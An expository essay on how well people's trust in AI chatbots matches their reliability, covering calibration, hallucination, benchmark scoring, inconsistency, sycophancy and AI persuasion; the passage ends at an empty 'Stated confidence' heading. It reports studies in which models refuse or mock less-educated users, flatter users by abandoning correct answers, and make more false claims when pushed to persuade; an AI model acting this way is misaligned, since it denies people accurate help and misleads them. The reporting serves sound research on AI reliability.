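# Trust in AI that is sometimes wrong, and confidence in human judgement as AI catches up

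## What it means for trust to match reliability

Trust in artificial intelligence is a person's expectation that an AI system will be right. People now consult such systems about symptoms, contracts, program code and homework, so it matters how accurate that expectation is. It is hard to know how much to trust them because they are more reliable on some questions than on others. Because of how developers build and train it, a chatbot can answer a string of ordinary questions correctly and then get an unusual one wrong in the same assured tone, and the user sees only the answer.

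Engineering psychologists studied trust in autopilots and factory controllers in the 1980s and 1990s, and researchers in human–computer interaction now run experiments in which people make decisions with advice from an AI. Both groups want people's trust to match the machine's reliability. This aim has several separate requirements, and a person can meet one while failing another.

### Trust and reliance

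*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines, treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person acts on the machine's answer. Researchers measure trust by asking people, usually with a questionnaire, and reliance by watching what they do.

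Trust and reliance often go together, but other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system without trusting it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they may accept its output by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision. In a chess experiment described in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023), players' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on the AI, but their confidence in the AI did not.

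Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting a right one in favour of something worse. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, and give an example of each. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* that overreliance covers only wrong answers, so a worker who accepts a correct but mediocre draft has not overrelied.

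A trust questionnaire cannot detect either error. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice. They concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people follow advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Someone may rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

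In most of these experiments, the participant answers first, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final one. Researchers disagree about what to count. If a participant starts with a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same wrong answer, and keeps it, researchers have traditionally counted this as overreliance. A newer method, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, excludes this case because the advice may have changed nothing. It covers only disagreements where one side is right, and measures how often people who began wrong switch to the AI's right answer and how often people who began right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Ten of the 22 studies use the traditional method and ten use the newer one, so two published rates of "appropriate reliance" may not be comparable.

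### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated person reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements, about 70% of those judgements are right (Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*). The simplest measure is mean confidence minus accuracy. Someone who is 85% sure on average and right 75% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points. For trust in an AI, the equivalent measure is the accuracy the user expects minus the accuracy the system achieves.

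In this simple measure, overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. A stricter version squares the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, then averages the squares over all the answers.

Discrimination is the ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones. Its measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more trust than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Statisticians call this number the area under the curve, and psychologists also use the names sensitivity and resolution.

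Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use an invented quiz-taker to show how widely calibration and discrimination can differ. She gets 60% of her answers right, and gives every right answer 90% confidence and every wrong one 80%. Her mean confidence is therefore 86%, which makes her overconfident by 26 points, but anyone who knew her habit could use her confidence to pick out every mistake. A second quiz-taker with the same score who says "60%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but that confidence would not help anyone find the errors.

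Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Li and Steyvers (2025) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that engineers can often rescale an AI's confidence scores after training, whereas improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training. Something similar holds for users. When told that a system is worse than they thought, they can lower all their expectations by ten points and still have no idea which answers to doubt. A researcher who collects only one overall rating of trust cannot tell whether users know which answers to doubt. Fleming and Lau make that point about self-ratings, where a single number mixes calibration with discrimination and only judgements collected case by case can separate them.

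### When to rely on the AI

The basic rule for a person choosing between their own answer and an AI's is to rely on the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right in that case. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this rule with designs that encourage users to doubt the AI whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Under the rule, a user with a 40% chance of being right should accept the answer of an AI with a 55% chance, while a user with a 97% chance should not defer to an AI with a 90% chance. This basic rule treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If wrongly accepting the AI's answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting it, the AI's chance of being right must exceed the user's by a larger margin.

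The words "in this case" matter because an assistant's reliability can vary with the type of question. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of common questions and 60% of obscure ones, while a user is right on 75% of both. Of every 100 questions, 80 are common and the rest are obscure.

| What the user does | Right on 80 common questions | Right on 20 obscure questions | Right in all |
|---|---|---|---|
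| Always relies on the assistant | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Never relies on it | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Relies on it only for common questions | 76 | 15 | 91 |

A user who expects the assistant to be right 88% of the time is correct about its average accuracy. Since 88 is more than 75, a user who applies the rule to averages will always rely on the assistant, and will get three fewer answers right in every hundred than they could. This user trusts the assistant 28 points too much on obscure questions and 7 points too little on common ones. Expecting 88% on every question gives a discrimination of 0.5. A user who expects 95% on common questions and 60% on obscure ones is just as well calibrated overall, but has a discrimination of about 0.77.

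The gain depends on the user telling the two kinds of question apart. If the user recognises every obscure question but mistakes a fifth of the common ones for obscure, the total falls to 87.8, slightly below the total from relying on the assistant blindly.

This also means that the more accurate assistant is not always the better one to work with. Imagine a rival that is right on 90% of questions of both kinds. Its average accuracy is higher, at 90% against 88%, but a user who knows the first assistant's weak spot scores 91% with that assistant. Li and Steyvers derive a similar result that holds more generally for AI systems that display a confidence score with each answer. A less accurate system whose scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones can help a person more than a more accurate system whose scores do not. The advantage disappears when the person is only guessing, because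 then they should defer every time. The derivation assumes that people know their own accuracy and follow the rule perfectly, which real users do not. Still, when Li and Steyvers had 110 online participants judge which colour of moving dots was most numerous, those whose AI's scores better separated right answers from wrong ones made better decisions.

How much a person relies on AI is separate from where they rely on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the shortfall from ideal decisions into two losses. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom when it and the person disagree, and discrimination loss comes from siding with it in the wrong cases.

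The example can show the second kind if its questions are yes-or-no and the user's errors are independent of the assistant's. The two then disagree on 31 questions in 100, and the best policy sides with the assistant on 22 of those, all of them common questions. A user who sides with the assistant on a random 22 of the 31 scores about 84. This user relies on the assistant exactly as often as the best policy does, so the whole loss comes from the choice of cases, though a score between the user's own 75 and the assistant's 88 can look like a sign of too little reliance.

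Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance by results alone. The user who scores 91 still accepts four wrong answers on common questions and rejects some right answers on obscure ones. Counted one by one, the first are overreliance and the second are underreliance, but nobody who knew only the type of question could have done better. I would keep the counts, which remain the usual measures in experiments, but a count above zero doesn't prove that anyone trusted badly.

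### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See, who had industrial automation in mind, had already seen that trust needs to be more than correct on average. They describe appropriate trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well trust matches the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how narrowly trust attaches to a part of the system or to a situation. With high functional specificity, a person trusts some functions more than others instead of judging the machine as a whole. With high temporal specificity, their trust changes as conditions change from moment to moment, and does not just reflect the long-run record.

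If the assistant were right on 88% of every kind of question, the user in the example would need only calibration. If its errors depend on circumstances, the user also needs the other two properties. A user without specificity trusts the assistant as much on obscure questions as on common ones. A reputation or a published test score can correct that overall level of trust, but it doesn't show how reliable the assistant is on the particular question being asked.

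Resolution can fail even when trust is specific. Suppose the user senses that obscure questions are harder for the assistant, and expects it to get 89% of common questions and 84% of obscure ones right. The average is still 88%, and the ranking is correct, so discrimination in the statistical sense is still 0.77. But both figures are above the user's own 75%, so the user relies on the assistant throughout and scores 88. Sensing that the AI is a bit weaker on some topics doesn't change when the user relies on it unless trust on those topics falls below the user's confidence in their own answer.

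### Three kinds of self-confidence

The reliance rule also depends on people's confidence in their own judgement, which may be no more accurate than their trust in the AI. Ma and colleagues argue that people's self-confidence is often a poor guide to their chance of being right, so even if the AI's confidence score were perfectly accurate, many users would still compare it with an inaccurate estimate of their own.

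Self-confidence can also mean confidence in one's unaided work, in work done with AI, or in one's ability to check what the AI produces. A student may rightly believe that an essay written with a chatbot is good but wrongly conclude that they could have written it alone. A programmer may write sound code yet miss a fault in code written by another person or an AI. The reliance rule depends on confidence in unaided work. Confidence in checking matters once the person looks for mistakes in the AI's answer.

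Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. According to the summary in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), workers reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were confident that they could do the task unaided or evaluate the AI's output. General trust in generative AI did not significantly predict critical thinking, which fits Lee and See's point about specificity. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot establish causation, but it does show that a claim that AI users are "more confident" should specify whether they are confident in the AI or in their own abilities.

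The phrase "loss of human trust" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that people trust themselves less. For example, a doctor who used to rely on her own readings of scans may begin to doubt them once a program reads scans as well as she does. It can also mean that people trust one another less, as when her patients won't accept her opinion until they have the program's. Lee and See's definition covers the second meaning without modification, because the trusted agent may be a machine or another person. Either loss can happen without the other, since the doctor may doubt herself while her patients still trust her, or stay confident while they begin to doubt her.

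## Why the same AI system is right in some circumstances and wrong in others

The imaginary assistant in the worked example was weak only on obscure questions, but a real chatbot has several weaknesses, and only some depend on the question. Its answer can also change by chance, because of a stray remark before the question, or because of information it has about the person asking.

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or fragment of a word. Developers build these models in two stages, and errors can enter at either one. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model to make it more useful and accurate, partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

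### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this failure to introduce a general account of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

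In pretraining, a language model learns to match written text. Many sentences have a date after the words "was born on", so the model learns that a date belongs there. The text repeats Einstein's birthday many times, so the model can learn it. If a person's birthday never appears in the text, the model has no pattern from which to work it out, but it will still tend to produce a date because such sentences continue with one. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would fail to match the text.

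Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on these errors by comparing writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them false ones picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Then, for any model,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

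where |V| is the number of valid statements. If the model has no information about a set of birthdays, its sorting is little better than a coin toss and goes wrong about half the time. Twice a half is one, so nearly every such birthday that it writes will be wrong. The two subtracted terms are small in this case. Each person has 364 wrong dates against a single right one and an "I don't know", which makes |V|/|E| tiny. The last term, δ, is a kind of miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model gives to all the statements above the threshold with how often such statements occur in real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

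The error rate depends on how many facts the model can't learn from its training text. The proof uses Alan Turing's estimate that, in a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be one the sample doesn't contain. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every statement in the training text is true, and real training text contains mistakes, which models also repeat.

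Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in a revised version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get national capitals wrong, and that these appear many times in training text. References to books and articles fit this pattern less well, because chatbots are known for inventing them even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a cause other than rarity, which is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

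Post-training removes many hallucinations, but according to the theory, some survive because developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave full marks for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention (declining to answer or admitting ignorance). On such a test, even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

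They propose a scoring rule that names a confidence level, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, for example, a mistake costs three points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, and should abstain. Ordinary grading is the special case in which t is zero.

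Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 to test how caution affects a model's score under ordinary grading. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The net scores below are points per hundred questions, with one point added for each right answer and one subtracted for each wrong answer.

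| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Net score, no safeguard | Net score, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised its net score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated a penalty equivalent to three or nine points per mistake, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

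The experiment shows that common tests reward guessing. It is reasonable to infer that these tests contribute to models' guessing, since developers use test scores to select data, designs and finished models, but the experiment does not trace any particular model's guesses to the tests its developer used.

Some tests now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In the original version, each model received 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, had no web access, and was told that abstaining was better than answering wrongly. The test reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all replies that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. The net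 score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 60 right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on the other 30. Its accuracy is 60% and its net score is 50. Its hallucination rate is 25%, because it gave a wrong answer to 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. But a user who got an answer had only a 14% chance of a false one, because 10 of the model's 70 answers were wrong.

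A model with a fairly low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. When the test was launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% but was right on only 16% of the questions. Those two figures imply that it was wrong on about 22%, even though it often abstained.

When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A later Artificial Analysis page for the same 6,000 questions lists a top score of 33, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The company changed the question set in October 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54. That version leaves out questions that had become too easy to separate the models, which lowers most scores. The 54 and 4.8 are therefore not on the same scale, and comparing them understates the improvement,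 if anything.

The new results also show that two strong models can fail in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and abstains on only about a tenth. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and abstains on most of the rest. Fable answers more questions correctly, but about 93% of the answers Carbon gives are right, compared with about 76% of Fable's (ignoring partly correct answers). Because Carbon usually abstains when it doesn't know the answer, users can see the limits of its knowledge more easily than they can with Fable, which usually guesses.

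### Chance and wording

Having a model answer the same question twice works as a safeguard because a model that is guessing often gives a different answer the second time. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and chatbots normally choose among the likely ones partly at random. Two people who ask the same question, or one person who asks it twice, can therefore get different answers.

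Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, measured how often this happens with advice on digital security and privacy. They took 270 questions from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and asked each of five models every question ten times. Automated judges scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 10 against a checklist and picked out the sentences that addressed each item. Another program compared those sentences for all 45 pairs of a model's ten answers to a question. A question counted as consistently answered if, on average, the program rated the two answers in a pair as more likely to support each other than not.

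| Model | Mean quality (of 10) | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 97.4% |

Llama 4 was the most consistent model and gave the worst answers. Different answers to the same question are a warning sign, but a model can also make the same mistake every time, so consistent answers aren't necessarily right.

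Some highly rated answers also contradicted each other. When Kim and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether HTTPS, the secure connection that browsers mark with a padlock, makes a website safe, two of its answers each scored 9 or more. One described HTTPS as both encrypting the connection and verifying the site's domain, while the other described it as only encrypting. A person who asked once would have seen nothing wrong with either answer. The percentages in the table may also leave out some contradictions, because a question can pass on its average even if a few of its 45 pairs conflict.

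Small additions to a question can have larger effects. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took existing tests of mathematics, health advice and resistance to harmful requests, and added text that should not change the right answer. Some of this text was on the same subject but did not help answer the question, and some pushed the model towards an error. It tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families.

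The main measure is the degradation rate, the share of a model's initially correct answers that became wrong after the addition. The flip rate is the share of all questions on which the model changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After the addition, it gets 12 of those wrong, but gets 10 right that it had missed. Its accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, but its degradation rate is 15% and its flip rate is 22%.

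Every model family had some degradation rates above 15%. On the health test, adding an irrelevant remark produced the highest rate, 27.2%. Larger models were usually more accurate but not always more stable, and the largest Mistral model was less stable than the smaller Mistral models.

Part of these degradation rates may reflect the run-to-run variation that Kim and colleagues measured, since a model with an 85% chance of answering a question correctly will fail on 15% of second attempts even if the wording stays the same. Another AI model grades the answers in the health test, which further complicates those results. An automated check confirmed that the additions had preserved the original task in at least 93% of the mathematics and health questions, but in only 35% of the harmful requests. Kondrup and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to the checking model refusing to handle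 such material, but the results on harmful requests are still weaker evidence.

### Who the user appears to be

A model can also answer the same question correctly for one person and wrongly for another. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting a short biography of an imagined user before each multiple-choice question. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. The test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from a set of school science questions. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3-8B. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results describe older models.

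On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when a biography described the user as less educated or as a non-native English speaker than when the question came with no biography. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both. On the science questions, Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small declines could have been chance. Country alone mattered less. Among highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama were about equally accurate for people from the United States, Iran and China, but Claude did worse for users from Iran on both tests.

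Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated, non-native users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. In one refusal, it said the subject "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village." The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. Claude had answered many of the same questions correctly for other people, so a gap in its training text could not explain these refusals.

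Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two explanations, but their experiment tests neither. The training text may contain the prejudice that non-native speakers are less competent. Human raters in post-training may also have rewarded models for withholding information that a user might misunderstand.

The design probably exaggerates the effect. Few people introduce themselves with a biography before asking a science question, and an AI wrote some of the biographies, which the researchers admit lean on stereotypes. But some chatbots now remember details from earlier conversations, so a model may have such information without the user supplying it each time. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

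StabilityBench comes close to a retest on newer models, though it is not a replication. In one part, a simulated user talks with the model before asking a question from the health test or the set of harmful requests. The user reveals something about themselves, either directly, such as their first language, education or health insurance, or through an assertive or hesitant style. After these conversations, the models mishandled up to 12.5% of the harmful requests they had previously handled correctly. On the health test, the corresponding rate exceeded 17%.

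That shows that newer models' answers still change in these conditions, but not that they are worse for disadvantaged users in particular. Every simulated user came with an earlier conversation, and Kondrup and colleagues say that the conversation, the user's traits or both could have caused the changes. They leave open whether answers are worse for some languages or styles than for others. To settle that, a study would have to keep the conversation the same and vary only the trait, as the older experiment did.

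### What the user wants to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. Its most likely source is post-training, in which developers ask people to compare answers and then adjust the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that a rater who doesn't know the subject may prefer an answer that confirms what they already believe. Training on such preferences teaches the model to confirm users' beliefs. Trust questionnaires have the same weakness, but the ratings in post-training also affect the model's later answers.

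By 2024, researchers had documented sycophancy in models that repeated users' mistakes, echoed their political views and apologised for errors they had not made. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models were more likely to endorse a misconception if the user appeared poorly educated, which links sycophancy to the previous cause.

StabilityBench includes three tests of this kind, based on a 2024 classification by Sharma and colleagues. In the first, the user asks a question and then proposes a wrong answer. In the second, a false statement precedes the question, such as a note before a geometry problem that the area is zero. In the third, the user only asks "Are you sure?" after the model has answered. All three made models abandon a substantial share of correct answers in mathematics, where the right answer does not depend on the user's point of view.

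Asking "Are you sure?" is a natural way to check an answer, but it gives the model no new evidence. The model may change its answer only because it readily gives way to users, and an unchanged answer may still be wrong because a model can repeat a mistake.

It is hard to say how much of this is sycophancy. The unhelpful but neutral remarks also caused many errors, and on the health test they did more harm than any of the sycophantic prompts. Some of the damage from a user's wrong suggestion may therefore come from the extra text rather than from any tendency to please. The contrast is clearest on the harmful requests, where only the wrong suggestion and the false statement pushed degradation above 10%, but the automated check also confirmed the fewest questions on that test.

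### What came earlier in the conversation

A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, or as much of it as the system can take in, and not only on the latest question. An early misunderstanding, a detail about the user or one of the chatbot's own mistakes can therefore affect later answers. A false statement near the start can lead to further false statements consistent with it, which researchers call snowballing. In a long conversation, a chatbot may also fail to use something the user said much earlier.

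The simulated conversations in StabilityBench isolate part of this effect because each ends with a question worded exactly as in the original test. They show that the answer can change after only a few turns, but they are too short to show how errors build up over an afternoon's work. Kondrup and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Tosato and colleagues in which including the conversation history made a model's behaviour more variable in some settings.

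Many questions can be answered without the earlier messages in the conversation. Kim and colleagues inspected 100 conversations that contained questions or requests about security and privacy, and only 10 of the 171 such messages depended on what had come before. A user could have asked any of the others again in a new conversation without leaving out anything the model needed. Mistakes in the first conversation wouldn't influence the new answer, though the model would still have the same gaps in its knowledge.

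### Language and product settings

If a chatbot is less reliable on facts that are rare in its training text, its reliability may also depend on the language it is used in. A fact that is common in English text may be rare in Estonian, though an Estonian village's history or a national tax rule may be more common in Estonian. The better a model applies what it learned in one language to another, the less this matters.

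The studies of everyday questions do little to settle how reliable AI is in other languages. Kim and colleagues kept only the English, non-toxic conversations, about half of their collection. Poole-Dayan and colleagues varied the user's command of English but asked every question in English, and StabilityBench takes its user traits from a mainly American setting. The reliability figures from these studies are for English, so someone who asks in another language has no good reason to assume that they apply.

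Users can also get a different model without noticing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. The researchers used both models through the same app, where a single setting could have determined whether a user got the wrong answer or the right one.

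Products make some of these choices automatically. For example, ChatGPT's automatic mode with GPT-5 sends a question either to a faster model or to one that reasons for longer. A chatbot may also search the web for one question and answer the next from what it learned in training. Searching reduces hallucinations about facts but doesn't help with counting errors, and a model that finds nothing useful may still guess.

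Experience with an AI product is a weaker guide than it seems, because the model and settings behind it can change. A person who got good answers last week may have been using a slower model with web access, and may now be using neither. Published scores are also a weaker guide than they seem, because people usually refer to a chatbot by its brand name, whereas Artificial Analysis lists different settings of the same model as separate entries.

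### Uneven ability across tasks

People tend to judge how hard a task is by how hard they find it themselves. Counting the letters in a short word is trivial for a person, but DeepSeek-V3 failed at it because, like most language models, it receives words as fragments called tokens. "DEEPSEEK" arrives as D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model does not receive each letter separately. Its difficulty with spelling had little to do with how well it could write an essay.

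AI systems can also fail on questions that are unlike most of their training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a riddle many people know, whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead, which some models may get wrong. Other tasks are hard for any computer. No amount of training will let a chatbot decipher a well-encrypted message without the key, so it should say it doesn't know the answer.

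The letter-counting failure dates from 2025, but reasoning models had already overcome it by then, so it isn't a permanent limit. However, someone whose app still used an older, non-reasoning model would have kept getting wrong counts.

A model's ability also varies by subject, which overall rankings don't show. When Jackson and colleagues compared models across business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences, three companies each had the top model in at least one field. General ability was a poor guide to factual reliability. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranked below the leading models of the day on most general tests, had a better net score than the newer and more capable Kimi K2 Thinking because it was less prone to guess.

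The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale within security and privacy. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored highest in five of the nine topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro in three and Claude Opus 4.7 in one. Llama 4 misread "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, as short for the antibiotic doxycycline. The worst answers were often to questions that depended on one precise fact. For example, Llama 4 wrongly said that Google Workspace can automatically delete inactive accounts.

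Such a question can be harder for a language model than a request for general advice on protecting a business, even though it looks easier. General advice appears in thousands of documents and has many acceptable answers, while the fact about Google Workspace may appear in only a few places and has one right answer. Users miss the error partly because the false reply is as fluent as the good advice.

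## How people judge whether an answer is right

Someone who asks a chatbot whether Google Workspace deletes inactive accounts, and cannot look it up, has only the reply to judge by. Readers treat several features of the reply as cues to accuracy: its length, how sure it sounds, whether it gives reasons or links, and how formal or friendly its tone is.

A cue helps people judge whether an answer is right only if it appears with a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and gives a detailed explanation with 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. Then 72 right answers and 9 wrong ones come with an explanation, so an answer with an explanation is right 89% of the time, compared with 80% for all answers. If the chatbot also explains 90% of its wrong answers, the counts are 72 and 18, and an answer with an explanation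 is right 80% of the time, the same as for all answers. Trust may rise in both cases, so an experiment has to compare trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones to show whether a cue is useful.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

Researchers can measure a language model's internal confidence in an answer from its next-word probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, they use the probability of the letter the model chose. Users normally see only the model's words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well those words convey the model's confidence.

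They had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answer multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answer trivia questions in a few words. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Each of 301 participants in the United States then read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right. In the first experiment, 122 of them saw the explanations the models wrote by default.

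| Model and questions | Discrimination of the model's internal confidence | Discrimination of readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. A score of 0.5 on this measure is chance, so the readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' confidence was much further from the models' accuracy than the models' internal confidence was. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high.

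The choice of questions probably enlarged that overestimate. The researchers picked questions from across the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated the models on this set. The choice of questions does less to explain readers' poor discrimination between right and wrong answers, which does not depend on how much accuracy they expected overall. Developers have since replaced all three models, and the gap may differ for newer ones.

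### Length and detail

In a second experiment, 179 participants read replies altered to give a long explanation, a short one, or only the answer and a statement of confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. Trust rose for both right and wrong answers, and participants' discrimination, or how well they told the two apart, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

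Detail can be an even worse guide to whether an answer is right when a model is trying to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, measured how far each person's opinion moved on a 100-point scale, and used another AI model, validated against professional fact-checkers, to check 466,769 of the claims.

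The most persuasive of the eight strategies was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the instruction to use facts also lowered the share of claims that were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate under that instruction and 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5 dropped from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Training the smaller open models to choose persuasive replies had a smaller effect, adding 2.3 points of persuasion and reducing accuracy by 2.2 points.

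When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. More likely, people respond to the number of claims, and a model pushed to produce many gets more of them wrong. Anyone who took the amount of evidence as a sign of its quality would have trusted these models most when they were least accurate.

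More recent models can out-argue professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

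Much of this advantage came from how much and how fast the AI wrote. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, whereas the AI replied almost instantly with 294. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters coached to beat it. Since the limit changed length and speed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

These experiments differ from asking a chatbot a factual question. The models were instructed to persuade, and a person can change their mind about a policy without believing anything false. The accuracy figures are also for 2025 models and may not hold for newer ones. Still, the conversations show how strongly people respond to a large number of factual claims that they have no practical way to check as they read.

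### Stated confidence

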